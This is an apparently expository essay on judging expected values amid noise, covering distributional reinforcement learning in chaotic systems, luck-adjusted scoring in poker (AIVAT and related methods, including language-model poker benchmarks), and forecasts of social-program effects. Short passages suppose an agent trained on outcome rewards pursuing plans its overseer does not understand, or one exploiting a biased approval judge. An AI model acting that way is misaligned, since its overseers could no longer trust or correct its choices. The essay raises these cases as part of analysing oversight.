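Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, compare how quickly single returns and distributions of returns can change with the starting state. They measure the difference between two distributions with the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

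Their Theorem 4.5 is about single returns. It assumes that a small gap between two states grows by a factor of at most K_f per step, and that the reward changes by at most K_R per unit of distance between states. The returns over T steps then differ by at most

K_R × ((γK_f)ᵀ − 1)/(γK_f − 1)

times the initial gap. Theorem 4.6 is about distributions of returns. It keeps the condition on rewards, which must also be bounded. It also assumes that when two states are a small distance apart, the distributions of their next states are at most K_P times that distance apart, and that γK_P is below 1. The distributions of returns then differ by at most K_R/(1 − γK_P) times the initial gap, even over an infinite number of steps.

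The bounds can be very far apart. With γ = 0.99, K_R = 1 and K_f = 1.1, γK_f is 1.089, and the bound on single returns after 100 steps is (1.089¹⁰⁰ − 1)/0.089, or about 57,000. If K_P is 1.0, the bound on distributions is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. For two states 0.001 apart, single returns could therefore differ by as much as 57, and the distributions of returns by at most 0.1. Actual single returns may differ by much less than 57.

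Rudd-Jones and colleagues point out that the means of two distributions can't be further apart than their 1-Wasserstein distance, so the limit of 100 also applies to expected values. Their theorems therefore don't show that expected values are jagged where distributions are smooth. They argue instead that learning the whole distribution makes the training errors better behaved.

They also note an exception. If the physics is deterministic and the agent sees the full state, each state leads to exactly one next state, so K_P equals K_f. If both are 1.1, γK_P is above 1 and Theorem 4.6 gives no bound. Wang and colleagues found jagged objectives in this situation.

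The theorem also requires the policy to change smoothly with the state, but its stated assumptions don't include this. For example, suppose a robot's state never changes, and its policy takes an action worth 1 per step if the state is above zero and an action worth nothing otherwise. This example satisfies the stated assumptions, but the return jumps at a starting state of zero.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues tested three learning methods on four chaotic tasks, with six runs each. In two tasks, the controller had to steady a chaotic map, either the logistic map or the two-dimensional Ikeda map, by nudging one of its settings. In the other two, a weak swimmer had to reach a goal by using swirling currents. One method, DQN, learned a single expected value for each action, while another, QRDQN, described each action's returns by 201 quantiles. QRDQN did better than DQN in the currents but had little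 or no consistent advantage on the maps, where successful control removes the chaos.

PPO needed about a fifth as much training as either and reached the highest returns on every task but the logistic map. Its value function predicts only the average return, so these results are not evidence that averages are too crude for chaotic tasks.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues object that an average can be misleading. A state that leads to +100 or −100 with equal probability has an expected value of 0, which matches neither result. The same is true of the expected value of Jill's drug B, but 0 is still the right number to compare with drug A's 90.

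### Why some ignorance helps

Rudd-Jones and colleagues expect the noise in most practical problems to make K_P much smaller than K_f. Small amounts of noise will often fail to do this in a single step. If noise is simply added to the next state, two nearby states lead to two copies of the same distribution, shifted apart by the distance between the next states without noise. The 1-Wasserstein distance between the copies equals this shift, so K_P still equals K_f.

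The smoothing takes several steps. Suppose an overseer of the logistic map knows the starting angle with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.001 radians. Averaging over this error multiplies the term cos(2ᵗθ) by exp(−(2ᵗ × 0.001)²/2). That factor is 0.59 after 10 steps, 0.12 after 11 and 0.0002 after 12. From then on, the expected reward is practically 1/2 at every step, whatever the starting angle.

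The overseer therefore only has to work out the first 11 steps and can use the long-run average for the rest. With γ = 0.99, the expected return can't change by more than about 830 per radian, although the exact return has no finite slope anywhere. Knowing the angle 1,000 times more precisely would add about ten steps to the calculation and raise this limit roughly 900-fold. Some noise or ignorance makes the expected value smooth enough to judge.

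Randomness in a robot's actions has a similar effect, but the amount matters. In *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024) trained the hopping robot to stand with four levels of random noise in its actions. Training succeeded with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.5. It failed at 0.005, where the objective was still too jagged, and at 5, where the noise smoothed away the solution. Too little noise also makes the policy gradient harder to estimate. *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (2026) bounds the variance of one standard estimate, and the bound grows in proportion to 1/σ² as the standard deviation σ of the action noise shrinks.

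Noise can also change which policy is best. In their 2024 experiments, Wang and colleagues started a simulated two-propeller drone on the best possible policy for hovering level. Its performance collapsed after one round of training and never recovered. The propellers have to push equally hard or the drone flips over, so even slight randomness ruins a policy that works perfectly without it. Training was improving the policy's expected value with noise, which was the wrong target because the drone would fly without noise.

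Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tilted the body of a simulated two-legged walker by 0.0005 degrees in either direction. Neither the policy nor the physics was random, yet the walker's paths were far apart after 50 steps and its total rewards varied a great deal. Small differences did not grow exponentially when the robot took no actions, so the training had created this chaos. No practical sensor would reliably detect such a tilt, so much of the uncertainty about what a real robot will do is unavoidable. Anyone choosing between two controllers therefore has to compare their average rewards across the possible tilts.

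The controllers that Young and Pugeault tested performed well on average return, but the researchers warn that the worst case often matters more for real machines. A bad fall lowers the average return only as much as the reward function penalizes it. If the simulator merely stops giving rewards after a fall, a controller that occasionally wrecks an expensive machine can still have the highest expected return.

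## Poker: scoring decisions with the luck removed

In the robot experiments, a learned value function replaced some of the real rewards, so its mistakes ended up in the training signal. Poker researchers keep the real result of every hand and use the same kind of estimate only to subtract luck from it. The average result then stays correct even when the estimate is poor.

Most of this research concerns two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear in stages. At each stage the players can bet, match a bet or fold, and a bet can be as large as a player's whole stack of chips. The best hand at the end wins the pot, unless one player folds first. Players measure results in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts a strong professional's winnings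 at about 5 big blinds per 100 hands (5 bb/100).

### 80,000 hands without a clear winner

In 2015, four of the world's best players played against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. Each played 20,000 hands over two weeks. Together they finished 732,713 chips ahead, with a big blind of 100 chips (Crowe, 2015, *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*). Claudico therefore lost about 9.2 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100).

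According to *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), professionals consider such a margin huge, but it was only on the edge of statistical significance. Spice and Watts (2015) called the match a statistical tie in the university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*. One professional, Bjorn Li, won 529,033 chips, while another, Jason Les, finished 80,482 chips behind the program.

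The noise in a single hand explains the tie. Claudico lost an average of 0.092 big blinds per hand. If that was about two standard errors, the standard deviation of one hand was about 13 big blinds, or 140 times the average loss. At that noise level, a professional with a usual edge of 0.05 big blinds per hand would have to play about 270,000 hands for the edge to reach two standard errors.

The organizers had already tried to reduce the luck by putting the professionals in pairs and in separate rooms, and dealing one member of each pair the cards that the program held against the other. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, says that this brings only a modest improvement.

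### Subtracting the luck of the cards

*Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance* (Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues, 2006) describes a hand in which the better player loses. Alice has a pair of jacks and Bob has a six and a five. Alice bets, Bob stays in, then two more sixes appear among the shared cards. Alice loses a large pot, but she plays the last round cautiously and loses less than most players would with her cards, so Zinkevich and colleagues conclude that she outplayed Bob.

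To put numbers on this, they start with a value function V, which guesses a player's final winnings from any point in the hand. Each time a card appears, they compare the new guess with the average guess over all the cards that could have come:

luck of a card = V(after this card) − Σ p(card) × V(after that card)

adjusted result = actual result − total luck of all the cards

Each card appears with its known probability p, so over many deals the first term has the same average as the second. The luck therefore averages zero however bad the guesses are, and the adjusted result has the same average as the actual one. This holds whatever strategies the players use, because they don't change the odds in the deck. Zinkevich and colleagues prove this and also show that a perfect value function gives the smallest variance of any unbiased method that uses the same known odds.

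Their poker version, DIVAT, takes its guesses from a simple betting strategy that an expert wrote. They tested it on 10,000 hands of limit hold'em (where bets have a fixed size) that an expert played against a poker program, using a strategy he knew would beat it. DIVAT reduced the standard deviation of a hand's result from 5.5 small bets to 2.0. After 500 hands, the adjusted results showed that the expert was winning, with a p-value below 0.0001, compared with 0.23 for the chips alone.

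Writing down a good strategy is hard in more complicated games. *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation* (White and Bowling, 2009) introduced MIVAT, which learns the value function from past hands by choosing the one that makes the adjusted results vary least. It was trained on 450,000 hands and tested on 50,000 others. In two-player limit hold'em between a program and people, MIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 58%, nearly as much as DIVAT. In two-player no-limit hold'em, which had no successful correction before, it reduced it by 23%.

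### How a poor judge can help

Suppose a player is all in, with every chip in the pot and one card to come. The player wins 100 with probability 0.8 and loses 100 otherwise. The bet has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 80.

A judge values the win at only +50 and the loss at −50. Its estimate of the bet is therefore 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 = 30, which is too low by 30. The same judge works much better as a correction for luck. After a win, the luck is 50 − 30 = 20, so the adjusted result is 100 − 20 = 80. After a loss, the luck is −50 − 30 = −80, so the adjusted result is −100 + 80 = −20. These results average 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 20 = 60, which is correct, and their standard deviation is 40.

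The same calculation works for other judges:

| Judge's values for a win and a loss | Judge used alone | Adjusted results | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +100 and −100 | 60 | 60 and 60 | 60 | 0 |
| +50 and −50 | 30 | 80 and −20 | 60 | 40 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 100 and −100 | 60 | 80 |
| −50 and +50 | −30 | 120 and −180 | 60 | 120 |

The last judge has the values backward, which makes the results noisier but doesn't bias them. Only the difference between a judge's two values affects the adjusted results. A judge who rated the win at 550 and the loss at 450 would be absurd if used alone, but would produce the same results as the judge with +50 and −50.

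Halving the standard deviation gives the same precision with a quarter as many bets. By the earlier break-even formula, the raw results become more accurate than the judge's verdict of 30 after about seven bets (80²/30²), and the adjusted results after about two.

Statisticians call this kind of correction a control variate, and they often multiply it by a constant chosen to fit the judge's estimates. Doubling the correction here would remove all the luck, because the judge's gap of 100 is half the true gap of 200. With the best constant, the remaining variance is 1 − ρ² times the original, where ρ is the correlation between the results and the correction. At a correlation of 0.7, the correction removes about half the variance.

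An approval-based reward would give this player 30 every time. The adjusted result uses the same judgment but also uses real outcomes to correct its bias. MONA gives up this advantage by design, because outcome-based rewards can also favor plans that the overseer doesn't understand. The luck adjustment wouldn't solve that problem, since it leaves every strategy's average reward unchanged. An agent trained on adjusted results would learn faster, but it would have the same incentive to pursue a harmful plan as one trained on raw results.

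### Correcting for the player's own choices

Luck in poker comes from players' random choices as well as from the cards. Good players have to act unpredictably, because opponents would soon fold to anyone who bet only with strong cards. A program therefore picks many of its actions at random, and some picks turn out better than others.

AIVAT, which Burch and colleagues developed, treats these choices like cards. Suppose a program bluffs with a certain hand a quarter of the time and otherwise checks (passes without betting). The value function rates the bluff at +20 and the check at −4, for an average of 2. AIVAT subtracts 18 from the result when the program bluffs and adds 6 when it checks. These adjustments average zero, since 0.25 × 18 equals 0.75 × 6. The method needs the program's exact probabilities, so it can't adjust for a human opponent's choices in the same way.

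AIVAT also averages over the private cards the program might have held. Suppose a program is equally likely to have a strong hand or a weak one. It always bets the strong hand and bets the weak one a third of the time, so after a bet it has the strong hand three times in four. The opponent calls, and the program wins 10 if its hand is strong and loses 10 if it is weak. AIVAT scores the hand as 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5, whichever hand it held. This is fair because the opponent couldn't see the program's cards and would have called either way.

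The proof that AIVAT is unbiased uses the same fact. Burch and colleagues group situations that differ only in cards the opponent can't see. The opponent takes each action with the same probability in all of them, so these unknown probabilities cancel, leaving only the odds in the deck and the program's own probabilities. With those weights, the average estimate after a choice equals the average estimate before it, so each correction averages zero. A player therefore can't raise their average score by changing strategy to suit the method.

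AIVAT removes more luck when its value function is more accurate. Burch and colleagues first tried it on Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game used in research. When a program played against itself with a nearly perfect value function, the standard deviation fell from 3.5 chips to 0.006. Against an opponent who called or raised at random, the value function was less accurate, and the standard deviation fell only from 5.8 to 1.4. When they also corrected for the opponent's random choices, it fell only to 1.8, because the value function misjudged those choices.

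A weak program then played a million hands of no-limit hold'em against itself. Counting the chips won or lost gave a standard deviation of 26.0 per hand. MIVAT reduced it to 21.3, and also averaging over the program's private cards reduced it to 16.1. AIVAT reduced it to 8.1, so it needs about a tenth as many hands as counting chips for the same precision.

### Matches against professionals

Burch and colleagues also applied AIVAT to DeepStack, a program that played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals in late 2016. DeepStack won 49.2 ± 22.0 bb/100 in chips and 48.6 ± 4.0 after the correction (95% confidence intervals). Burch and colleagues say that AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 85%, enough to draw the same conclusion from 1/44 as many hands. The widths of the two intervals suggest a factor closer to 30. By either figure, AIVAT removed more of the variance here than with the weak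 program, probably because DeepStack estimates the value of a hand more accurately.

The correction matters most for individual players. Eleven professionals finished the 3,000 hands that the organizers asked for, and three of them ended ahead in chips. The adjusted results put DeepStack ahead of all eleven, and significantly ahead of ten. The chip counts showed a significant win for DeepStack against only four. These are five of the eleven:

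| Player | DeepStack's winnings in chips (bb/100) | DeepStack's winnings after correction (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | −51.5 ± 57.5 | 7.0 ± 11.9 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | −8.7 ± 75.3 | 41.1 ± 13.8 |
| Kaishi Sun | 0.5 ± 72.9 | 36.3 ± 11.6 |
| Phil Laak | 77.4 ± 67.7 | 21.2 ± 14.3 |
| Muskan Sethi | 214.4 ± 101.9 | 100.9 ± 18.4 |

Based on the corrected figures, Laak seems to have played better against DeepStack than Lesnoy did, though their intervals just overlap. Ranking them by chips would instead put Lesnoy well above Laak.

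DeepStack also played 28 matches that continued until one side had lost all its chips. It won 14 and lost 14, so its estimated chance of winning a match was 0.5 ± 0.2. Burch and colleagues corrected this estimate for luck using a very simple value function, each player's share of the chips, and got 0.59 ± 0.018. Getting an interval that narrow from wins and losses alone would take about 3,000 matches.

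Pluribus, a program for six-player hold'em, lost chips in its main experiment, which consisted of 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) lists its raw result as −7.0 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 8.8. After adjustment with AIVAT, a method that reduces the effect of luck, the result was +4.8 with a standard error of 2.5. This suggests that the program played better than the professionals but was unlucky.

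The two figures are compatible because the raw standard error of 8.8 is easily large enough to allow for a true win rate of 4.8. The corrected result is 1.9 standard errors above zero, which passes a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, but not by much. Pluribus would have needed to play about 124,000 hands to get the same standard error from chips alone.

### Language models at the poker table

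In March 2026, Provost and colleagues used AIVAT to test language models against GTO Wizard AI, a poker program that had beaten the strong older program Slumbot by 19.4 ± 4.1 bb/100. Each model played 5,000 hands from a written description of the game, without tools or examples. All of them lost:

| Player | Luck-adjusted result (bb/100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
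| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 ± 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 ± 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 ± 10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 ± 7.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 ± 9.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 ± 12.5 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 ± 15.1 |
| A program that never bets or calls | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | −64.9 ± 15.0 |
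| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −107.9 ± 9.1 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 ± 15.3 |

Provost and colleagues call the ± figures standard deviations of the match. If they are standard errors of the averages, the top five models are too close to rank, but GPT-5.3 at its highest setting is clearly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4o did no better than a program that folds whenever it can't check.

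The models cost about $5,200 to run. The AIVAT correction reduces the number of hands needed roughly tenfold, so equally precise results from chip winnings alone would have cost about $52,000.

The scores measure expected value against one opponent, GTO Wizard AI, which doesn't adapt to how others play. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chose rock would break even on average against someone who chose at random, but would lose every time to an opponent who noticed the habit. The benchmark misses weaknesses like this, and Provost and colleagues suspect that the models have many because they vary their play too little.

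Newer models had done better by May 2026. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, report −13.2 ± 2.5 bb/100 for GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting and −17.0 ± 2.8 for Claude Opus 4.7. With advice from human experts, selected automatically for each situation, GPT-5.5 improved to −5.7 ± 2.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 to −8.7 ± 6.4. If these ranges are also standard errors, GPT-5.5's improvement is probably real, but Claude Opus 4.7's could easily be luck.

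### Choosing the estimate after seeing the cards

The luck averages out to zero only if the choice of value function doesn't depend on how the cards fell. Someone who chooses it after seeing the cards can get almost any answer.

Suppose the player in the all-in example wins 100. An evaluator who wants to show a loss could value a win at 1,000 and a loss at 0, for an average of 800. The luck of the winning card is then 1,000 − 800 = 200, so the adjusted result is 100 − 200 = −100. If the player had lost, the evaluator could have chosen other values to turn the loss into a win.

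Kim and Sandholm had a computer assign a value to each situation in the 10,000 Pluribus hands, using whatever values made the adjusted results vary as little as possible. Each of the 14 players, including Pluribus, then appeared to win at least 200 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). They can't all have won, because one player's winnings are another's losses, and poker players consider even 10 bb/100 immense.

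In a second experiment, the computer searched for values that made a chosen player appear to win or lose as convincingly as possible. It could make each of the 14 players appear to win and also appear to lose, each time by at least 19 standard errors. The hands never changed, so the correction alone produced these contradictory conclusions.

To avoid this problem, Kim and Sandholm recommend choosing the value function before looking at the hands it will adjust. They know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule, and they stress that the original Pluribus result was correct. White and Bowling had also searched for values that reduced the variance, but they measured the benefit on separate hands.

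### Giving uncertain hands less weight

Kim and Sandholm also found a way to make better use of an unreliable value function. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each estimate a variance describing its uncertainty. A hand's adjusted result is a fixed number plus a weighted sum of these estimates, so its variance can be calculated from their uncertainty. They averaged the hands, weighting each by 1 divided by this variance, so that hands with doubtful corrections counted less.

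Kim and Sandholm split the Pluribus hands into ten parts and adjusted each part with a model trained on the other nine, so that no hand was adjusted using values fitted to it. They didn't have the program's probabilities, so they could correct only for the cards.

| Method | Pluribus's result (bb/100) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | −7.0 | 8.8 |
| White and Bowling's method | −9.8 | 8.5 |
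| Gaussian process, equal weights | −2.5 | 9.9 |
| Gaussian process, weighted by certainty | −2.2 | 7.5 |
| AIVAT with Pluribus's own probabilities | +4.8 | 2.5 |

Weighting reduced the standard error from 9.9 to 7.5, so the same precision takes 43% fewer hands. But the 9.9 is for the Gaussian process with equal weights, which was noisier than counting chips. Compared with counting chips, weighting saves about 27% of the hands, and knowing Pluribus's probabilities helps far more.

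Weighting can also bring back bias. Suppose a player averages a win of 1 chip in the 90% of hands with small pots and a loss of 9 chips in the 10% with large pots, and so breaks even overall. If large pots get half the weight because the value function's estimates for them are less certain, the weighted average is (0.9 × 1 − 0.05 × 9)/0.95, or about +0.47 chips per hand.

Kim and Sandholm argue that their Gaussian model avoids this problem because its uncertainty depends only on the situation, not on the result. The problem remains in this example because the weight and the average result both depend on pot size. They estimate, though, that the bias in the Pluribus data is small, at about 0.3 bb/100.

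### What makes poker a favorable case

The correction for luck depends on knowing the odds. The cards dealt from a shuffled deck are unpredictable, but the probability of each card is known exactly. If the assumed odds are wrong, the correction no longer averages zero.

For example, suppose the all-in bet wins 70% of the time, but the evaluator still assumes 80%. The true mean is now 40. The judge with values of +50 and −50 still produces adjusted results of 80 and −20, but they now average 0.7 × 80 − 0.3 × 20 = 50, which is 10 too high. The judge with the correct values, +100 and −100, gives 60 every time, so its results look perfectly consistent even though they are 20 too high.

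Poker also limits how much one hand can matter. In the GTO Wizard Benchmark, each player starts every hand with 200 big blinds and can't lose more than that. Several thousand hands therefore give a good idea of the average, because no later hand can be a million times larger. Hands finish quickly, and players can play thousands of them under the same rules.

White and Bowling suggest also using the method in computer simulations, where every chance event is a call to a random number generator with known odds. This could help when the random draws have visible effects. It would help much less in a chaotic simulation where the luck lies in tiny differences between starting states. The correction would still average zero, but if the value function gives two nearly identical starts the same value, it can't be used to identify which one was lucky.

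Outside games, it can be hard to tell luck from ignorance. Suppose Jill's drug B cures everyone, but an evaluator treats each patient's result as a fair coin toss between +100 and −100. The evaluator would count every cure as 100 points of luck and adjust its score to 0, which would hide the evidence that the drug works.

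## Social interventions: average effects and individual lives

Unlike the odds of each card in poker, the odds that a parent will lose a job or that a child will stop doing homework are unknown, so anyone judging a social program has to estimate its effects from experience. Researchers have tested how well people and computers predict both individual lives and a program's average effect on many lives. Forecasters have done much better at predicting average effects, though with some serious failures.

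### Predicting what happens to a family

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports on the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested predictions about individuals. The data came from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Researchers had interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers, visited their homes and given the children tests. By the time the children were 9, the study had 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families.

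The organizers chose six outcomes at age 15. Two were about the child: school grades and grit, or perseverance. The other four were eviction, material hardship, whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job, and whether that caregiver had taken part in job training. Teams saw the outcomes for half the families and predicted them for the rest. In all, 160 teams made valid submissions, and many used machine learning.

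The organizers scored the predictions with

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of guessing the average)

A score of 0 means the predictions were no better than guessing the average for every family, and 1 means they were perfect. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model did nearly as well with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the outcome itself or a closely related measure at age 9.

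The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, so combining them helped very little.

Predictions with a low R² can still reflect useful knowledge. About 6% of families in the training data had been through an eviction, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*. Suppose that a tenth of families have a 22% risk of eviction and the others have a 4.2% risk. Someone who knew every family's exact risk would score an R² of only about 0.05, because most families keep their homes even in the high-risk group. But that person would know every family's expected value, and would know that one group's risk is about five times the other's.

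### What the data left out

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions of grades were so poor. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far from the winning model's predictions.

The average squared error of a prediction has two parts. Irreducible error is the variance in outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the average squared gap between the prediction and the true average outcome for such people.

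The interviews identified several sources of irreducible error. A girl the researchers call Bella had a stable childhood, but her father died after the age-9 interviews and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy called Charles, who got 1.75. That term he attended an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother stopped this and his grades recovered.

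Other causes were already present at age 9, but the survey missed them. Hennessey described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest answer available, but they fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. A better question could have captured some of this, so the error is irreducible only for a given set of variables.

Learning error was probably large too. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two values, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. The teams could learn from the grades of only 2,121 children. The best model's R² of 0.19 for grades leaves 81% of the variation unexplained, and nobody knows how much of that a better judge could have predicted. The Challenge shows that individual lives were hard to predict from these data, but it doesn't show that the teams had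 found the right averages.

### Why an average effect is easier

Lundberg and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate a group's average well even when the people in it vary a great deal. For example, suppose tutoring raises grades by 0.1 points on average, and children's grades have a standard deviation of 0.7. If half the children get tutoring, it explains only about 0.5% of the variation in grades. But in a trial with 2,000 tutored and 2,000 untutored children, the standard error of the difference is 0.022, so the true effect is about 4.5 times the standard error.

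Because children are assigned to groups at random, events such as losing a parent or spending a term in the basement will lower both groups' averages by about the same amount and nearly cancel in the comparison. Someone forecasting the effect of tutoring therefore doesn't have to predict which children will have bad luck, or even know how common it is, unless tutoring helps those children more or less than others.

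This is why a trial can measure an average effect. An overseer who gives approval-based rewards has a harder job because they must estimate the effect before seeing any results.

### Experts and GPT-4 as forecasters

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results of an experiment on motivation. Online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, and the researchers compared 15 treatments, including different pay rates and psychological encouragements. The experts' average forecasts correlated with the workers' actual effort at 0.77.

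The average forecast was also more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. This is partly a matter of arithmetic:

(error of the average)² = average of the squared errors − variance of the forecasts

If the true effect is 6 and two experts forecast 4 and 10, their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. Subtracting the variance of the forecasts, 9, gives the squared error of their average, 1. If both forecasts were 3 higher, the experts would disagree just as much, but their average would be off by 4 instead of 1, because averaging removes the error due to disagreement but not a shared bias.

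Experts as a group were more accurate than nonexperts, but no better at ranking the treatments. Academic rank and number of citations did not correlate with accuracy.

Language models can make similar forecasts. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), collected 70 survey experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans. They asked GPT-4 to answer in the role of many different Americans, with and without each treatment, and took the difference between the average answers as its forecast. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 measured effects and were at least as good as those of human forecasters.

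The team published a revised version in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted before the model's training cutoff, so GPT-4 was not just reproducing results from its training data. But it systematically overestimated the effects. Its predictions were about twice as large as the real effects, according to a commentary by the economist Steve Bickley. He adds that combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

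### A high correlation can hide a large bias

A correlation of 0.85 is compatible with forecasts that are twice too large because correlation ignores scale. It doesn't change if someone multiplies every forecast by the same positive number, or adds the same amount to all of them. Both of the judges in this table have a perfect correlation with the measured effects:

| Program | Measured effect | Judge who doubles effects | Judge who subtracts 5 |
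|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | −4 |
| B | 2 | 4 | −3 |
| C | 4 | 8 | −1 |

If the programs cost the same and one must run, both judges correctly choose C. But the second judge would rather run none, having concluded that they all do harm. If C's cost is equivalent to 6 units of benefit, the first judge would approve it, resulting in a net loss of 2 units.

Ranking programs by their effects is easier than estimating the size of each effect, because errors that affect all the programs equally don't change their order. Similarly, if an agent is choosing among actions that take the same resources, doubling every approval-based reward wouldn't change which action is best. The sizes matter when the actions take different amounts of resources, or when the agent could do nothing instead.

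Researchers can use past trials to correct a model that exaggerates effects by a constant factor. If its forecasts have consistently been twice the measured effect, they can halve the next one. This works only if the new program is like the old ones, and it doesn't correct a bias toward particular programs.

For example, suppose that 99 programs have effects of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 99, and a judge forecasts them all perfectly. The judge also forecasts an effect of 100 for another program that has no effect. The correlation between forecasts and effects across the 100 programs is 0.94, but the program the judge rates highest is the worst one. An agent trained on this judge's approval would learn to choose that program every time.

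Correlations that pool many studies can also mislead. Suppose one study has two treatments with effects of 1 and 2, and another has two with effects of 9 and 10. A judge who forecasts 2 and 1 for the first study and 10 and 9 for the second has a pooled correlation of 0.97, but gets the order wrong in both. The correlation is high because the judge knows which study has the larger effects, but that doesn't help someone choose between the treatments within either study.

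*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) warns against relying on such averages across studies. It tests language models on two field experiments that raised COVID-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden. It notes that most of the favorable evidence comes from pooled correlations or from online experiments in which people read a text and report their attitudes.

### The gym programs that nobody could rank

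Forecasters did badly at predicting the results of a large experiment on exercise. In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, Milkman and colleagues (2021) tested 54 four-week programs that encouraged members of an American gym chain to exercise. Thirty scientists designed the programs, and 61,293 members took part. About 45% of the programs significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%. The most successful program gave members small rewards for coming back after a missed workout.

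Milkman and colleagues also asked independent judges to forecast the results. The judges failed to predict which programs would work best.

The programs' similar effects may partly explain this failure. Suppose two programs have effects 2 points apart, and a judge's forecast for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors follow a bell curve, the judge ranks the programs correctly 92% of the time. If the effects are only half a point apart, that falls to 64%. Individual members' erratic habits don't explain the failure, because each program had more than 1,000 members on average.

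Noise in the trial also makes judges look worse than they are. If the programs' true effects vary about as much as the errors in measuring them, the predictions of a judge who knew every true effect would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with the measured effects. For the same reason, the best measured result among 54 programs probably overstates that program's true effect. Even if all the programs were equally effective, the highest measured effect would typically be about 2.3 standard errors above the average.

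These excuses don't make the forecasts more useful for choosing a program. The break-even formula implies that a trial is well worth running when a judge's errors are as large as the differences between the options. GPT-4 also did worse on this kind of experiment. In the *Nature* study's second archive, which covers 606 effects from 15 megastudies, its predictions correlated less with the results than they did for the survey experiments, though about as well as pooled experts' predictions.

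### Language models and what people actually do

In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested a GPT model on 276 field experiments from leading economics journals, on subjects such as job discrimination and incentives in schools. For each of 1,261 conclusions, the model chose among the true result, its opposite and no relationship. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

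Chen and colleagues removed the effect sizes from the conclusions, so they tested only whether the model could predict the direction of each effect. They asked each question several times. The model was right almost every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong almost every time on 18%. Its errors were therefore mostly systematic, and asking again would not have corrected most of them. It had particular trouble with experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

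Some of these results may have been in the model's training data. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) avoids this problem by giving models economists' preregistered plans, then comparing the models' forecasts with results released after their training data ended. Across 3,068 forecasts for 39 papers, it finds small errors for many kinds of programs. These errors are better evidence about predicting effect sizes than a correlation would be, but small errors are easy to achieve when the effects are small. If every effect were between −0.1 and 0.1 standard deviations, always guessing zero would never be off by more than 0.1.

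The clearest evidence of bias comes from *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026). Li and Ji used data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in an experiment with 11 ways of encouraging concern about climate change. Three small, inexpensive language models simulated each person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to act, on scales from 0 to 100.

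The models were nearly as good at predicting individuals as two ordinary regression models that had learned from real answers. They were much worse at predicting average effects:

| Average error, in points out of 100 | Language models | Regression models |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Average effects of treatments | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

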